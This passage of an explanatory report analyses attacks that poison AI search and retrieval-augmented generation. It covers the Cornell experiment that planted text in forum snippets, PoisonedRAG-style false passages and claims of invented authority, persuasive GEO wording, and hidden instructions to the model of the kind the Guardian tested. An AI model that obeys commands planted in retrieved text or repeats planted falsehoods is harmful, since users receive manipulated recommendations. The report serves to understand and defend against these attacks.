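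Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that a passage's position has only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval, even though controlled tests often show a strong one. In real result lists, both good and misleading passages appear in positions the model favours and in ones it doesn't, so the advantages largely cancel out. Rearranging the passages to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them.

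That finding concerns average accuracy, but position could still help or hurt the one page an attacker cares about, especially in a long list. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) studied systems that retrieve images as well as text. It reports that models made less use of evidence in the middle of the list, and that this worsened as the list grew, while results for the first and last places changed little. Co-STORM, another of the agents in the Cornell study, cuts the text from each round of full-page retrieval to 1,000 words, so it may never process whatever comes last. A system that shows the model only titles and snippets, then lets it choose which pages to open, also gives the top result an advantage before the model has read any page in full.

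### The Cornell Tech experiment

Most of the experiments so far start with the bad page already in the search results. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often such a page would get there. Their 176 questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency, restaurants and how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract. They chose topics where people often rely on community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so their findings do not describe searches in general.

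They gave the questions to three open-source deep-research agents. STORM researches each question from three perspectives, and Co-STORM simulates a discussion among several AI experts. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and selects the passages that best match each section of its report. All three used Google search results and GPT-4o-mini.

In runs without planted text, UGC made up between 16.7% and 23.4% of the retrieved pages, and most of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one UGC page for two or more questions. STORM had 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, and STORM and Co-STORM had 37 in common. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it, so a page retrieved for 8 of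 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.5.

An attacker cannot know how a user will word a question or which searches the agent will write, but a comment on a page that recurs in search results can be retrieved for many versions of the question. This opportunity varies by topic. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Xfinity but only one about supplements for weight loss.

For the main attack, the researchers chose the UGC page that each agent had retrieved most often for a topic. Whenever the agent retrieved that page again, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to its search snippet. The original snippets had about 25 words, so the addition made up about a third of what the agent read from that page. They also tested altering the snippets of the three most frequently retrieved pages at once. In a third test, they added about 130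 words to the end of full Reddit threads, again using three pages.

| Agent | Poisoned text | Exposure | Mention rate, exposed runs | Mention rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One snippet | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three snippets | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Three full threads | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | One snippet | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three snippets | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
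| STORM | Three full threads | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | One snippet | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three snippets | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Three full threads | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

With one poisoned snippet, between a fifth and just over a third of all reports named something that does not exist. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but according to the detailed results, that range is the mention rate over exposed runs.

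The full-thread test measured whether a long page would dilute the effect of the planted text. That text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet they named the product in 29.7% to 52.5% of exposed runs. Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with the attack on one snippet and find them similar for Co-STORM and modestly lower for the others. The test with three snippets is a closer match because it also used three pages, and compared with that test, the rate over exposed runs was 9 to 12 points lower for all three agents. Dilution therefore weakened the attack somewhat, even though the planted passage was ten times as long.

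The length of the text added to snippets also mattered. On the Xfinity questions, Co-STORM named the invented service in 15.4% of exposed runs when the addition had about 8 words, 72.2% with 13 words and 100% with 21. Longer text had less effect on OmniThink, where the rate never went above 50%. OmniThink selects passages by how closely they match a section of the report, so extra words have no effect if it doesn't select the passage that contains them.

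Some subjects were harder to attack than others. With one poisoned snippet, Co-STORM named the fake cryptocurrency in 30.0% of exposed runs, the fake Mexican restaurant in 62.5% and the fake brunch spot in 88.9%. STORM never named the cryptocurrency but named the two restaurants in 27.3% and 70.0% of exposed runs. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. That would fit the evidence on learned knowledge, since GPT-4o-mini has presumably learned much more about the main cryptocurrencies than about restaurants near Austin. But several topics had only 11 questions, so a few runs could change these percentages a lot.

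### Working the product rule

For Co-STORM with one poisoned snippet, exposure times the mention rate over exposed runs gives the mention rate over all runs:

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307

Zhang and colleagues call exposure the bottleneck. This is plainly right for citations. Co-STORM stores every snippet it retrieves as evidence, and it cited the poisoned page in every exposed run, so its citation rate equaled its exposure rate, 60.6%. The claim is less clear for mentions, because only 50.6% of exposed runs produced one. Exposure in every run would have raised the overall mention rate from 30.7% to 50.6%, but a mention in every exposed run would have raised it to 60.6%, so there was more to gain at the writing stage.

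Exposure is still the harder limit for an attacker to overcome. As the Xfinity questions show, a few more words can greatly increase the chance of a mention once the model has the text. In these simulations, no choice of words could increase exposure, which depended on the agent's searches and Google's ranking. Choosing more pages did increase it, but only slightly for Co-STORM, from 60.6% with one page to 66.1% with three. That increase alone would have raised the mention rate from 30.7% to 33.4%, but the rate reached 40.9%. Most of the gain came from a higher mention rate among exposed runs, possibly because the product now appeared more than once in the retrieved text.

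A further test shows more clearly what happens when exposure is low. After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers in this way. Zhang and colleagues then collected 460 questions from such forums, most of them about substances with little or no good evidence behind them, and simulated an attack on Co-STORM that promoted an invented compound. The text reached the agent for 99 questions and the report named the compound for 46:

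0.215 × 0.465 = 0.100

The mention rate in exposed runs was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main test. Exposure was only about a third as high, because these questions were more varied and led to fewer of the same pages. If exposure had matched the main test, the overall mention rate would have been about 28% instead of 10%. Retrieval therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 10% and the main test's 31%.

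Chen and colleagues, Shah and Ozgur, and Dong and colleagues all inserted the bad page into the search results, so their figures correspond to success rates in exposed runs. The 31.4% success rate for Gemini 3 Flash applies only once the attacker's page is in the results. At the exposure rate found for the supplement questions, the attack would succeed in less than 7% of all answers.

The exposure figures from Cornell are probably somewhat high. Zhang and colleagues picked each target by watching which pages the agents retrieved, but a real attacker would usually have to guess from ordinary searches. They also didn't account for the delay before Google updates its copy of a page, or the risk that a moderator deletes the comment first. However, they put the planted text at the end of the snippet or thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, which would lower the figures.

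The second factor depends on the model that writes the report, which was GPT-4o-mini in all of these tests. The range that Chen and colleagues found across 13 newer models suggests that another model could lower the mention rate sharply or barely change it. Nobody has measured this rate for the commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues could not intercept those agents' searches and considered it unethical to plant false text on the live web.

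In a count of the commercial agents' citations for the same 176 questions, user-generated content (UGC) made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations. 102 UGC pages recurred across questions, including an Xfinity video cited 19 times. Only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to UGC. The attack would therefore have far fewer visible targets in OpenAI's product, although citations may not include every page an agent has read.

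### Whether more searches make answers safer

Searching several times should bring back more legitimate pages to check a planted page against, and some of the evidence supports this. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini gave a faulty answer in 90.5% of runs after a single automatic search. The rate was 77.8% when the model could choose to search up to three times, and 57.4% in a deep-research system.

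To test whether the number of searches was responsible, an experiment compared a model that could stop searching at any point with one that had to use all its searches. The first gave faulty answers in about 74% of runs, whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches. The second gave them in 49.9% of runs with three searches, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. Extra searches reduced the rate of faulty answers, but the model seldom made them when they were optional.

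This test favoured the defender in one important way, because the fabricated page appeared only in the first set of results and every later search added only genuine pages. On the live web, a fabricated page can reappear in the second search or first appear in the fifth. If each search independently has a 10% chance of returning the page, the chance that at least one of ten searches returns it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real searches on one topic overlap, so the true figure would be different, but adding searches can never lower the chance of exposure.

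The Cornell results fit this pattern. STORM retrieved 28.4 pages per question and had the highest exposure to a single poisoned page, 76.2%. OmniThink retrieved 5.9 pages and had the lowest, 57.4%. The agents differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Retrieving more pages did not make up for STORM's greater exposure. STORM named the product in 48.6% of exposed runs, almost the same as Co-STORM, which retrieved fewer than half as many pages.

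Extra searches make an answer safer only if they reduce the mention rate over exposed runs by more than they increase exposure. That requires pages the attacker doesn't control and a model that uses them to check the claim. Shah and Ozgur describe a run in which GPT-5 searched and read 162 times and still failed to put a series of events in the right order. Among the more resistant models that Chen and colleagues examined, DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, at 4.9 times per question, and attacks on it succeeded in 9.1% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.4 times per question, and attacks on it succeeded in 0.8% of cases.

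Whether a search finds evidence against a false claim also depends on the question. If one page gives a false date, the search may also retrieve pages with the correct date, and the model then has to resolve the contradiction. If a page recommends an invented restaurant near Austin, the search retrieves other pages that recommend different restaurants. None of them mention that the invented one doesn't exist, and the model can add it to a list of recommendations without contradicting them.

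## False evidence, persuasive wording and hidden instructions

The shop selling the vinegar weed spray could publish a review claiming that the spray killed 94% of weeds in a university trial that never took place. The review could be clearly written, quote a gardener and answer the question "how do I remove weeds without chemicals?" in its first line. It could also include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading the page to recommend the spray first.

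Each of these features could steer an overview in a different way. The trial is false evidence, which works because a model relies on retrieved text for its facts. The clear writing and the quotation are persuasive wording. They need not contain anything false, and they work if the model is more likely to use text with such wording. The hidden line is a command, which works because a language model receives its instructions and the retrieved pages as one stream of text and may follow an instruction wherever it appears. Security researchers call a command in retrieved content an indirect prompt injection.

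A fact-checker could catch an invented trial but would find nothing wrong with persuasive wording. A hidden instruction is neither true nor false, so fact-checking doesn't apply to it, but a filter may recognise it as an instruction.

### The two conditions of PoisonedRAG

Much of the research on false evidence builds on an attack called PoisonedRAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, considered an attacker who chooses a question and a wrong answer to it, such as "Tim Cook" for the name of OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker then adds texts to the database that a RAG system searches. Each planted text has to meet two conditions:

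1. The retrieval condition: the text is among the top-k for the question.
2. The generation condition: the model gives the wrong answer when the text is its only context.

Meeting the retrieval condition means the run is exposed. The generation condition is a simplified version of a mention in an exposed run, because it leaves out the honest pages that a real context usually contains.

In the earlier toy example, the two best pages for "remove weeds without chemicals" scored 1.00 and 0.96. If the system passes two pages to the model, a planted text needs a score above 0.96 to meet the retrieval condition. If two planted texts both scored above 1.00, the model would read only those texts.

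A planted text must both be retrieved and lead the model to the wrong answer, and it can easily do only one of these. Texts that only repeated the question filled every place in the context, but they produced the wrong answer for just 2% to 6% of questions because they didn't contain it. False passages with no wording added to match the question took 99% of the places for one set of questions, but only 48% and 36% for two others. PoisonedRAG therefore combines a part that resembles the question with a part that makes the false claim. GPT-4 wrote the second part in fewer than three attempts on average.

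Zou and colleagues compared attackers who could and could not inspect the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker can calculate a text's score and change its wording to raise it. This is realistic when a company uses a publicly available retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, so they copy the question into the text to make the two similar.

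Access to the retriever made little difference. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the attack succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of the questions in the three sets when the attacker had access, and on 97%, 99% and 91% without it. Zou and colleagues suspect that adjusting the words had slightly damaged the meaning of some texts, while the question's own wording may have helped to sway the model. Keeping the retriever secret would therefore offer little protection to a system that chooses texts only by similarity.

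### Database size and the number of planted texts

In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, which consist of real searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text. They planted five texts for each question, and the system passed the five top-ranked texts to the model. They then repeated the attack on a much larger database made from the English Wikipedia.

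| Questions from | Size of original database | Success | Success in 21 million Wikipedia texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million texts | 97% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million texts | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million texts | 91% | 94% |

These are black-box results with PaLM 2. Results across all eight models on the original databases ranged from 88% to 99%. Database size hardly mattered, because extra texts can keep a planted text from being retrieved only if they match the question better, and most of the millions of texts are about something else.

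The number of planted texts mattered much more. Success rose with their number up to five, then levelled off because there were only five places to fill. In the original databases, five planted texts took 96%, 100% and 89% of those places. The success rates therefore come from a model that was given almost nothing except the attacker's texts.

When the system passed on 50 texts instead of five, at most a tenth of them could be planted. The additional genuine texts cut the success rate by more than half, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

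The attack also has a narrow reach. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the planted texts changed none of the answers in the black-box setting. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker writes a new set of texts for every question, whereas in the Cornell Tech experiment one popular forum thread turned up for many questions on a topic.

### Attacks with a single text

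Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planting five texts is impractical because that many are expensive to place and easier to notice, and they outnumber the honest evidence. The team checked 50 ordinary questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five results.

Three later attacks use one poisoned text per question. CorruptRAG, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. One version uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite it. AuthChain, introduced in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), covers every element of the question and claims recent backing from a suitable institution. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the false answer into a story in which new findings overturn the accepted answer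 and several authorities agree.

All three studies used 100 questions from each of the same three datasets and also tested PoisonedRAG with a single text. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest success rate across all combinations of model and dataset.

| Attack, with one text | Six models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o (*One Shot Dominance*) | Four GPT models (*Practical Poisoning Attacks*) | Four small open-weight models (*ToxicRAG*) |
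|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 25–69% | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG | not tested | 84–98% | 28–77% |
| AuthChain | 74–90% | not tested | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | not tested | 61–91% |

The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The four GPT models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Lu and colleagues used two Llama and two Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These models are far smaller than those in commercial search products.

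One poisoned text is clearly less effective than five when the texts only state the false answer, as PoisonedRAG's do. Newer attacks make up most of the difference by giving the model a reason to discount the other retrieved texts. How much they make up is uncertain, because each team reported that its own attack worked best, and both CorruptRAG and AuthChain did worse when another team tested them.

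Different ways of counting successes may explain part of the gap. *One Shot Dominance* counted any answer that contained the false claim, which would include answers that mentioned the claim only to reject it. Lu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the answer adopted the claim. They also used different models and a different retriever, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

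The ToxicRAG results come from searches over far fewer texts than the datasets' sizes suggest. Natural Questions has 2.7 million texts, but Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 127 of them, plus 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the collection was planted. The planted share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO, where the system searched 9,139 genuine texts. The attack's success rate fell in the same order, from 86–91% on Natural Questions to 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this is the pattern one would expect if competition from genuine texts makes the attack harder.

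Most of the attacks that failed on MS-MARCO did so because no planted text was retrieved. The system retrieved at least one planted text for 66% of those questions and gave the wrong answer to about 62%. Assuming that no attack succeeded without a planted text being retrieved, the small models answered wrongly in about 94% of the cases where one was (62/66).

Attacks could succeed without ranking high in the context. For Natural Questions, a ToxicRAG text was the top result for only 47% of questions, compared with 90% for PoisonedRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more with every model. This fits the earlier finding that a text's position among the retrieved results matters less than whether it is retrieved at all.

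### False claims against correct texts

A false text usually has to compete with correct ones. *One Shot Dominance* tested this with 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. The researchers made the plain false texts by replacing the correct answer in genuine documents. In a second version, they added claims of institutional backing. They then raised the share of correct documents from half to three quarters.

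| Model | Plain text, half correct | Plain text, three quarters correct | With invented backing, half correct | With invented backing, three quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 7.6% | 71.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 55.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 46.1% |

When three quarters of the documents were correct, they almost eliminated the effect of the plain falsehood, at least on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They were much less effective against the version that invented an institution's support. GPT-4o resisted the plain version best of the three models but had no such advantage against the one with invented support.

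The comparison may overstate the effect of authority. A document with one answer swapped can still contain details that fit the original answer, as in the older experiment by Longpre and colleagues. The added passage named a source to trust, but it also gave the false answer some coherent support. Schuster and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they changed only the source labels.

### Wording that models prefer

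Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) named generative engine optimization in *GEO*, which tested changes to a page's presentation. They built a simple answer engine that gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question, then had a language model edit a page in one of nine ways. They measured the page's visibility mainly by its share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning.

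Adding quotations, statistics or citations helped most, raising visibility by roughly 30% to 40%. Smoother prose also helped. Repeating keywords, an old technique for ranking in ordinary search, did not help.

The effect depended on a page's rank. When all five pages received added references, visibility rose by 115.1% for the page ranked fifth and fell by 30.3% for the page ranked first. Visibility is a share of one answer, so pages can gain only if others lose. The fifth-ranked page also started from a much smaller share, which makes its percentage gain look larger.

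These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the experiment began with pages already given to the model, so it didn't measure whether an edit helps a page get retrieved. It also measured the effect of including a statistic without distinguishing real figures, which improve a page, from invented ones, which plant false evidence.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) largely failed to reproduce the benefit in *C-SEO Bench*, a larger test covering question answering and product recommendations. Most of the edits were ineffective, and moving a document higher in the model's context helped more. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same method, as one would expect when they share a single answer.

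Chen and colleagues found no such effect of position, but they moved three pages that all made the same recommendation, while *C-SEO Bench* promoted individual documents. A better position probably makes more difference to a single document than to a group with the same recommendation.

Newer methods adapt the edit to the page. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes one that adds a few points above the original text, answering the query directly in the page's tone. If the added points are accurate, this is ordinary editing, and human readers may benefit as well. The same edit could also put a false claim at the top of a page.

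Anyone testing these methods on a live product also has to allow for answers that change without any edit. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study by Schulte and colleagues that followed four AI search products for 45 days. It compared sources from different days using the Jaccard score, the number of shared sources divided by the number that appear in either set. The score was only about 0.34 to 0.42. At that level, two answers with eight sources each would share four or five.

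Repeating the same question within 24 hours produced similar variation. A marketer who asks a question once before an edit and once after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the edit. Schulte and colleagues propose starting with seven or eight repetitions per question, but the survey warns against using that number as a universal standard because it comes from a small set of Swiss queries.

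### Commands addressed to the model

A planted command can work if the system retrieves it and the model obeys it, even if it does nothing to make a false claim believable. Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with planted commands that told the model what to answer. With five commands per question, the commands succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, 93% from HotpotQA and 71% from MS-MARCO. Part of the shortfall came from retrieval, since the commands made up only about three quarters of the retrieved passages for Natural Questions and MS-MARCO.

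One command per question can also be enough. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, this approach succeeded in 64% to 95% of cases, depending on the GPT model and the dataset. *One Shot Dominance* reports lower success rates, from 18% to 77%, for HijackRAG, a command-based attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed that attack, described in *HIJACKRAG*, to exploit the retriever as well as the model.

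Models differed greatly in how often they followed hidden commands. HijackRAG succeeded in 47% to 77% of cases with GPT-4 but only 18% to 22% with Llama 3 70B. The rate for a given model also varied with the form of the command. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 25% to 49% of cases with HijackRAG and 64% to 78% with the commands that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used.

A command is easier to recognise than false evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language model as a detector on Natural Questions. It caught 95% of the commands and wrongly flagged 1% of clean texts, reducing the attack's success rate to 6%. In the test with CorruptRAG, the planted false claim contained nothing that the detector treated as an instruction. The detector caught 10% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

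In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected real websites for consumer products and used an automated search to find text that made a model rank a chosen product higher. The method reliably promoted products that the model had placed near the bottom, and the attacks also worked on Perplexity, a live search tool. Even without an attack, models differed in how much weight they gave to a product's name, its page and its position in the context.

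In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested Bing and Perplexity, and how GPT-4 and Claude choose between plugins. The right text on a page could make the model promote the attacker's product and discredit its competitors. The researchers describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by adding such text whatever the others do, but the answers get worse for everyone when all of them add it.

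For *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show* (2024), the Guardian tested whether text hidden from human readers could change ChatGPT's answers. It built a web page for a camera and asked ChatGPT whether the camera was worth buying. Without hidden text, the answer was positive but balanced. When hidden text instructed ChatGPT to give a favourable review, the answer was entirely positive, even though the page also contained negative reviews. Hidden fake reviews also influenced the answer, even without instructions.

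That last result separates two features that people often combine: whether text is hidden from readers and whether it tells the model what to do. A fake review hidden from readers is false evidence, while a visible sentence telling AI systems to recommend a product is a command. Removing invisible text would stop the hidden review but not the visible command.

These tests may overstate how readily current products follow a planted command. The live tests date from 2024, and the newest model in the laboratory tests was DeepSeek-V3-0324, from March 2025. Providers have since worked on training models to treat retrieved text as information and to take instructions only from the user and the operator. Chen and colleagues tested newer models, but their attacks used coordinated, invented recommendations. A model that resists such recommendations may not resist planted commands, or vice versa.

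### Sorting a mixed page

The vinegar-spray review uses all three methods at once, so a researcher couldn't tell from a recommendation for the spray which one had worked. To find out, the researcher could prepare eight versions of the page, with every combination of the false trial, the persuasive wording and the hidden command present or absent, and ask the system the same question many times with each version. If the system recommended the spray only when the command was present, the command would be responsible.

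The three methods could also reinforce one another. The direct answer in the first line might get the page retrieved, which gives the hidden command a chance to work. In a test that skipped retrieval, the wording might seem to have no effect, even though the command would never have reached the model in a real search without it. The researcher would therefore have to record exposure as well as mentions, as in the Cornell Tech experiment.

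The invented trial is false evidence, but it may also work as persuasive wording because it includes a statistic, and adding statistics was one of the edits that helped in the GEO experiments. To separate the two effects, the researcher could replace the invented figure with a true one that is equally precise but less flattering. If the model still preferred the page, the preference would come at least partly from the form of the sentence.

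Invented authority, such as the institutional backing claimed in AuthChain, is another borderline case. The claim is false, and a fact-checker could refute it by contacting the institution. But like persuasive wording, it is meant to make a different claim more convincing. CorruptRAG's text is close to a command, because its description of other sources is in effect an instruction to disregard some of them. It is still phrased as a statement, and the detector treated it as one.

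One page can combine several of these methods, so the categories describe ways of influencing a model better than they describe whole pages. A defence may stop one method without affecting the others on the same page. For example, deleting the hidden line from the vinegar review would make the page look more respectable but leave the false trial evidence in place.

### What the laboratory grants the attacker

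The success rates in the database experiments depend on several things that an attacker on the open web would have to achieve first.

The most obvious limitation of these experiments is that the researchers added texts directly to the database. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically do this through Wikipedia, citing an estimate that at least 6.5% of its documents could be maliciously edited. However, the estimate comes from a study of training data, where a bad edit only has to survive until someone copies the site. To affect an AI overview, the edit also has to remain in the search engine's index until someone asks a relevant question.

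Retrieval was also close to certain. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG reached the model for 98% to 100% of questions, because the retriever looked only at similarity and the attacker knew the exact question. On Natural Questions, 98% exposure and an 85% success rate with GPT-4o imply a success rate of about 87% among exposed questions. If exposure were as low as in the Cornell test on dietary supplements, the overall rate would be:

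0.215 × 0.87 = 0.19

The same text would succeed less than a quarter as often, even though it would be just as convincing. This estimate is only illustrative, because the two experiments used different models and questions. It also leaves out the quality signals and spam filters that a web search engine applies.

In the laboratory, rewording the question did little to weaken the attacks. AuthChain's success rate changed by no more than six percentage points in any test, while PoisonedRAG's fell from 91–99% to 79–93%. Live search is less stable. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites work by Grossman and colleagues in which small changes to a question altered the sources of AI overviews more than those of conventional search results.

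A laboratory database also stays the same after an attacker plants a text, while live search results change. The survey reports that Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in the United States and Germany and compared the pages from two dates two months apart. Only 18% overlapped for AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. A planted page may therefore disappear from an overview by the next month without anyone having identified it as false, or appear later without further effort by the attacker.

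The instructions to the model are closer to real conditions. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the researchers told the model to answer from the supplied texts and to say it didn't know if they held no answer, which resembles grounding in a search product. But a chatbot's context may also include earlier conversation. When three rounds of related conversation came before the question, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. *One Shot Dominance* suggests that the earlier conversation may have contained support for the correct answer.

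The standard datasets may contain too few correct texts to compete with a planted one. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore tests attacks on five common datasets and on expanded versions with more correct texts close in meaning to each question. The expanded versions better represent questions about well-known facts, which thousands of web pages may state correctly. For an obscure product or a new local business, the web may have even fewer correct texts than the original datasets have for each question, and an attacker can choose to target such topics.

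## Questions that few pages answer

A planted page has the least competition on a question that few other pages answer. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for search queries that return few or no results, often because they are obscure or rare. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) also includes queries whose results are "deeply problematic", so a void can contain many pages if few of them are reliable.

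### One relevant page or a thousand

Suppose a search system passes the eight highest-scoring pages to the model. If 1,000 honest pages answer the question, a planted page must score higher than at least 993 of them to reach the model. If only one honest page answers the question, the planted page can score lower than that page and still reach the model, because seven places remain.

The shortage of pages also helps the planted page when the model writes the answer. For the well-covered question, the model also reads seven honest pages and has probably learned the answer in training, but for the question that few pages answer, it reads at most one page that disagrees. Both factors in the product rule therefore rise. With invented figures, if exposure rose from 5% to 90% and the mention rate over exposed runs rose from 20% to 80%, the mention rate over all runs would rise from 1% to 72%.

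A search engine can avoid this problem by not writing an answer. Google's confidence requirement should often prevent an overview when few pages answer the question, but it sometimes fails.

Most data voids are harmless until something leads people to search for the term, according to Golebiewski and boyd. An attacker can also invent the term. In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls people who built up web content around new terms to draw in anyone who searched for them. An invented event works similarly, because honest publishers have no reason to write about something that never happened.

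### The hot-dog experiment

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter, tested such a void for a BBC article of February 2026, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the central passage. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". It claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. Germain put himself first, followed by a mix of invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

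Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the ranking when he asked about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. ChatGPT did too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to find the page. Without a record of what Claude retrieved, nobody can tell whether it found the page and rejected it or never found it.

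Some of the chatbots' answers included a note that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously, although the page offered no other support for its claim.

Germain also published a page about invented traffic police who were supposedly brilliant at hula-hooping. He described it in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. While they were talking, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, typed the query into Google, and the overview described two of the invented officers, one in Portland and one in Miami. Her search shows that the false answers also reached someone other than the page's author.

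Press coverage then added more pages about the hot-dog claim. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the overview answered that no prominent ones were known for it. After further questions, Google mentioned a case in which fabricated blog posts had tricked AI systems into naming a fictional champion. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT's answer named Germain but attributed the claim mainly to a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page and several follow-ups.

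Gizmodo suspected that the companies had intervened, and Germain says they told him they were already working on the problem. But the new articles could have changed the answers without any intervention, since both chatbots were now describing the hoax. The change may also have been incomplete, as The Donut's newsletter *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick had still worked on AI Overviews the night before. The two outlets may have searched at different times or used different words.

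Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with a page saying she had won a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she asked still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim now appeared on more pages, including his BBC article and several blog posts. If he is right, the BBC article helped his claim beat a rival one even though it called his claim false. This was only one attempt, but it is consistent with the first claim having an advantage when few pages answer a question.

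### Retrieval or training

Schneier's headline calls the experiment training-data poisoning, but Landymore explains in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that it exploits the web searches AI tools run when their training data lacks the answer. The delay of less than 24 hours strongly supports Landymore's explanation.

A company normally needs months to go from collecting training text to releasing a model. Training could explain the result only if Google and OpenAI had both collected Germain's page, trained on it and released new models within a day. Retrieval would only have required their search systems to visit the page.

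Two other details are consistent with retrieval. Gemini reproduced the page's text almost word for word, according to Gizmodo, and the answers changed soon after Germain edited the page. A direct test would be to ask the same model the same question with web search switched off. If it no longer named Germain, the claim could not have come from its weights. A later model might name him even without search, because its training data might include the page or articles about it.

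### From hot dogs to health and money

An absurd question may be weak evidence about serious ones. Gizmodo points out that Google's data showed no measurable search interest in the topic. A single page could therefore dominate it, whereas many pages usually compete to answer a question that matters to many people. A model may also be less likely to repeat a medical claim than a harmless boast.

Germain replies that companies already influence AI answers about health and money. He found an AI answer that repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies were free from side effects. In another case, information about a medical product came from a fake study that a company had put online. Google's AI results for "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey" and "the best gold IRA companies" (firms that sell retirement accounts holding gold) drew on press releases promoting the companies that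 those results ranked highly. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, had shown him the hair-transplant example.

These examples show that the problem also affects questions people do ask. A search for Turkish hair clinics returns plenty of pages, but many of their publishers have something to sell, as do the companies that put themselves first in listicles (articles that rank or recommend several products). The lack of independent information is still a data void in the broader sense that Golebiewski and boyd use.

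The examples don't show how often this happens. They came from people looking for failures, and Germain didn't report how many queries gave sound answers. Some of the companies in the press releases may also deserve their ranking. The gummies example is stronger because the answer contained a specific false claim. Together with the hot-dog experiment, it makes a good case that the method could work on serious questions, but its success rate on them is unknown.

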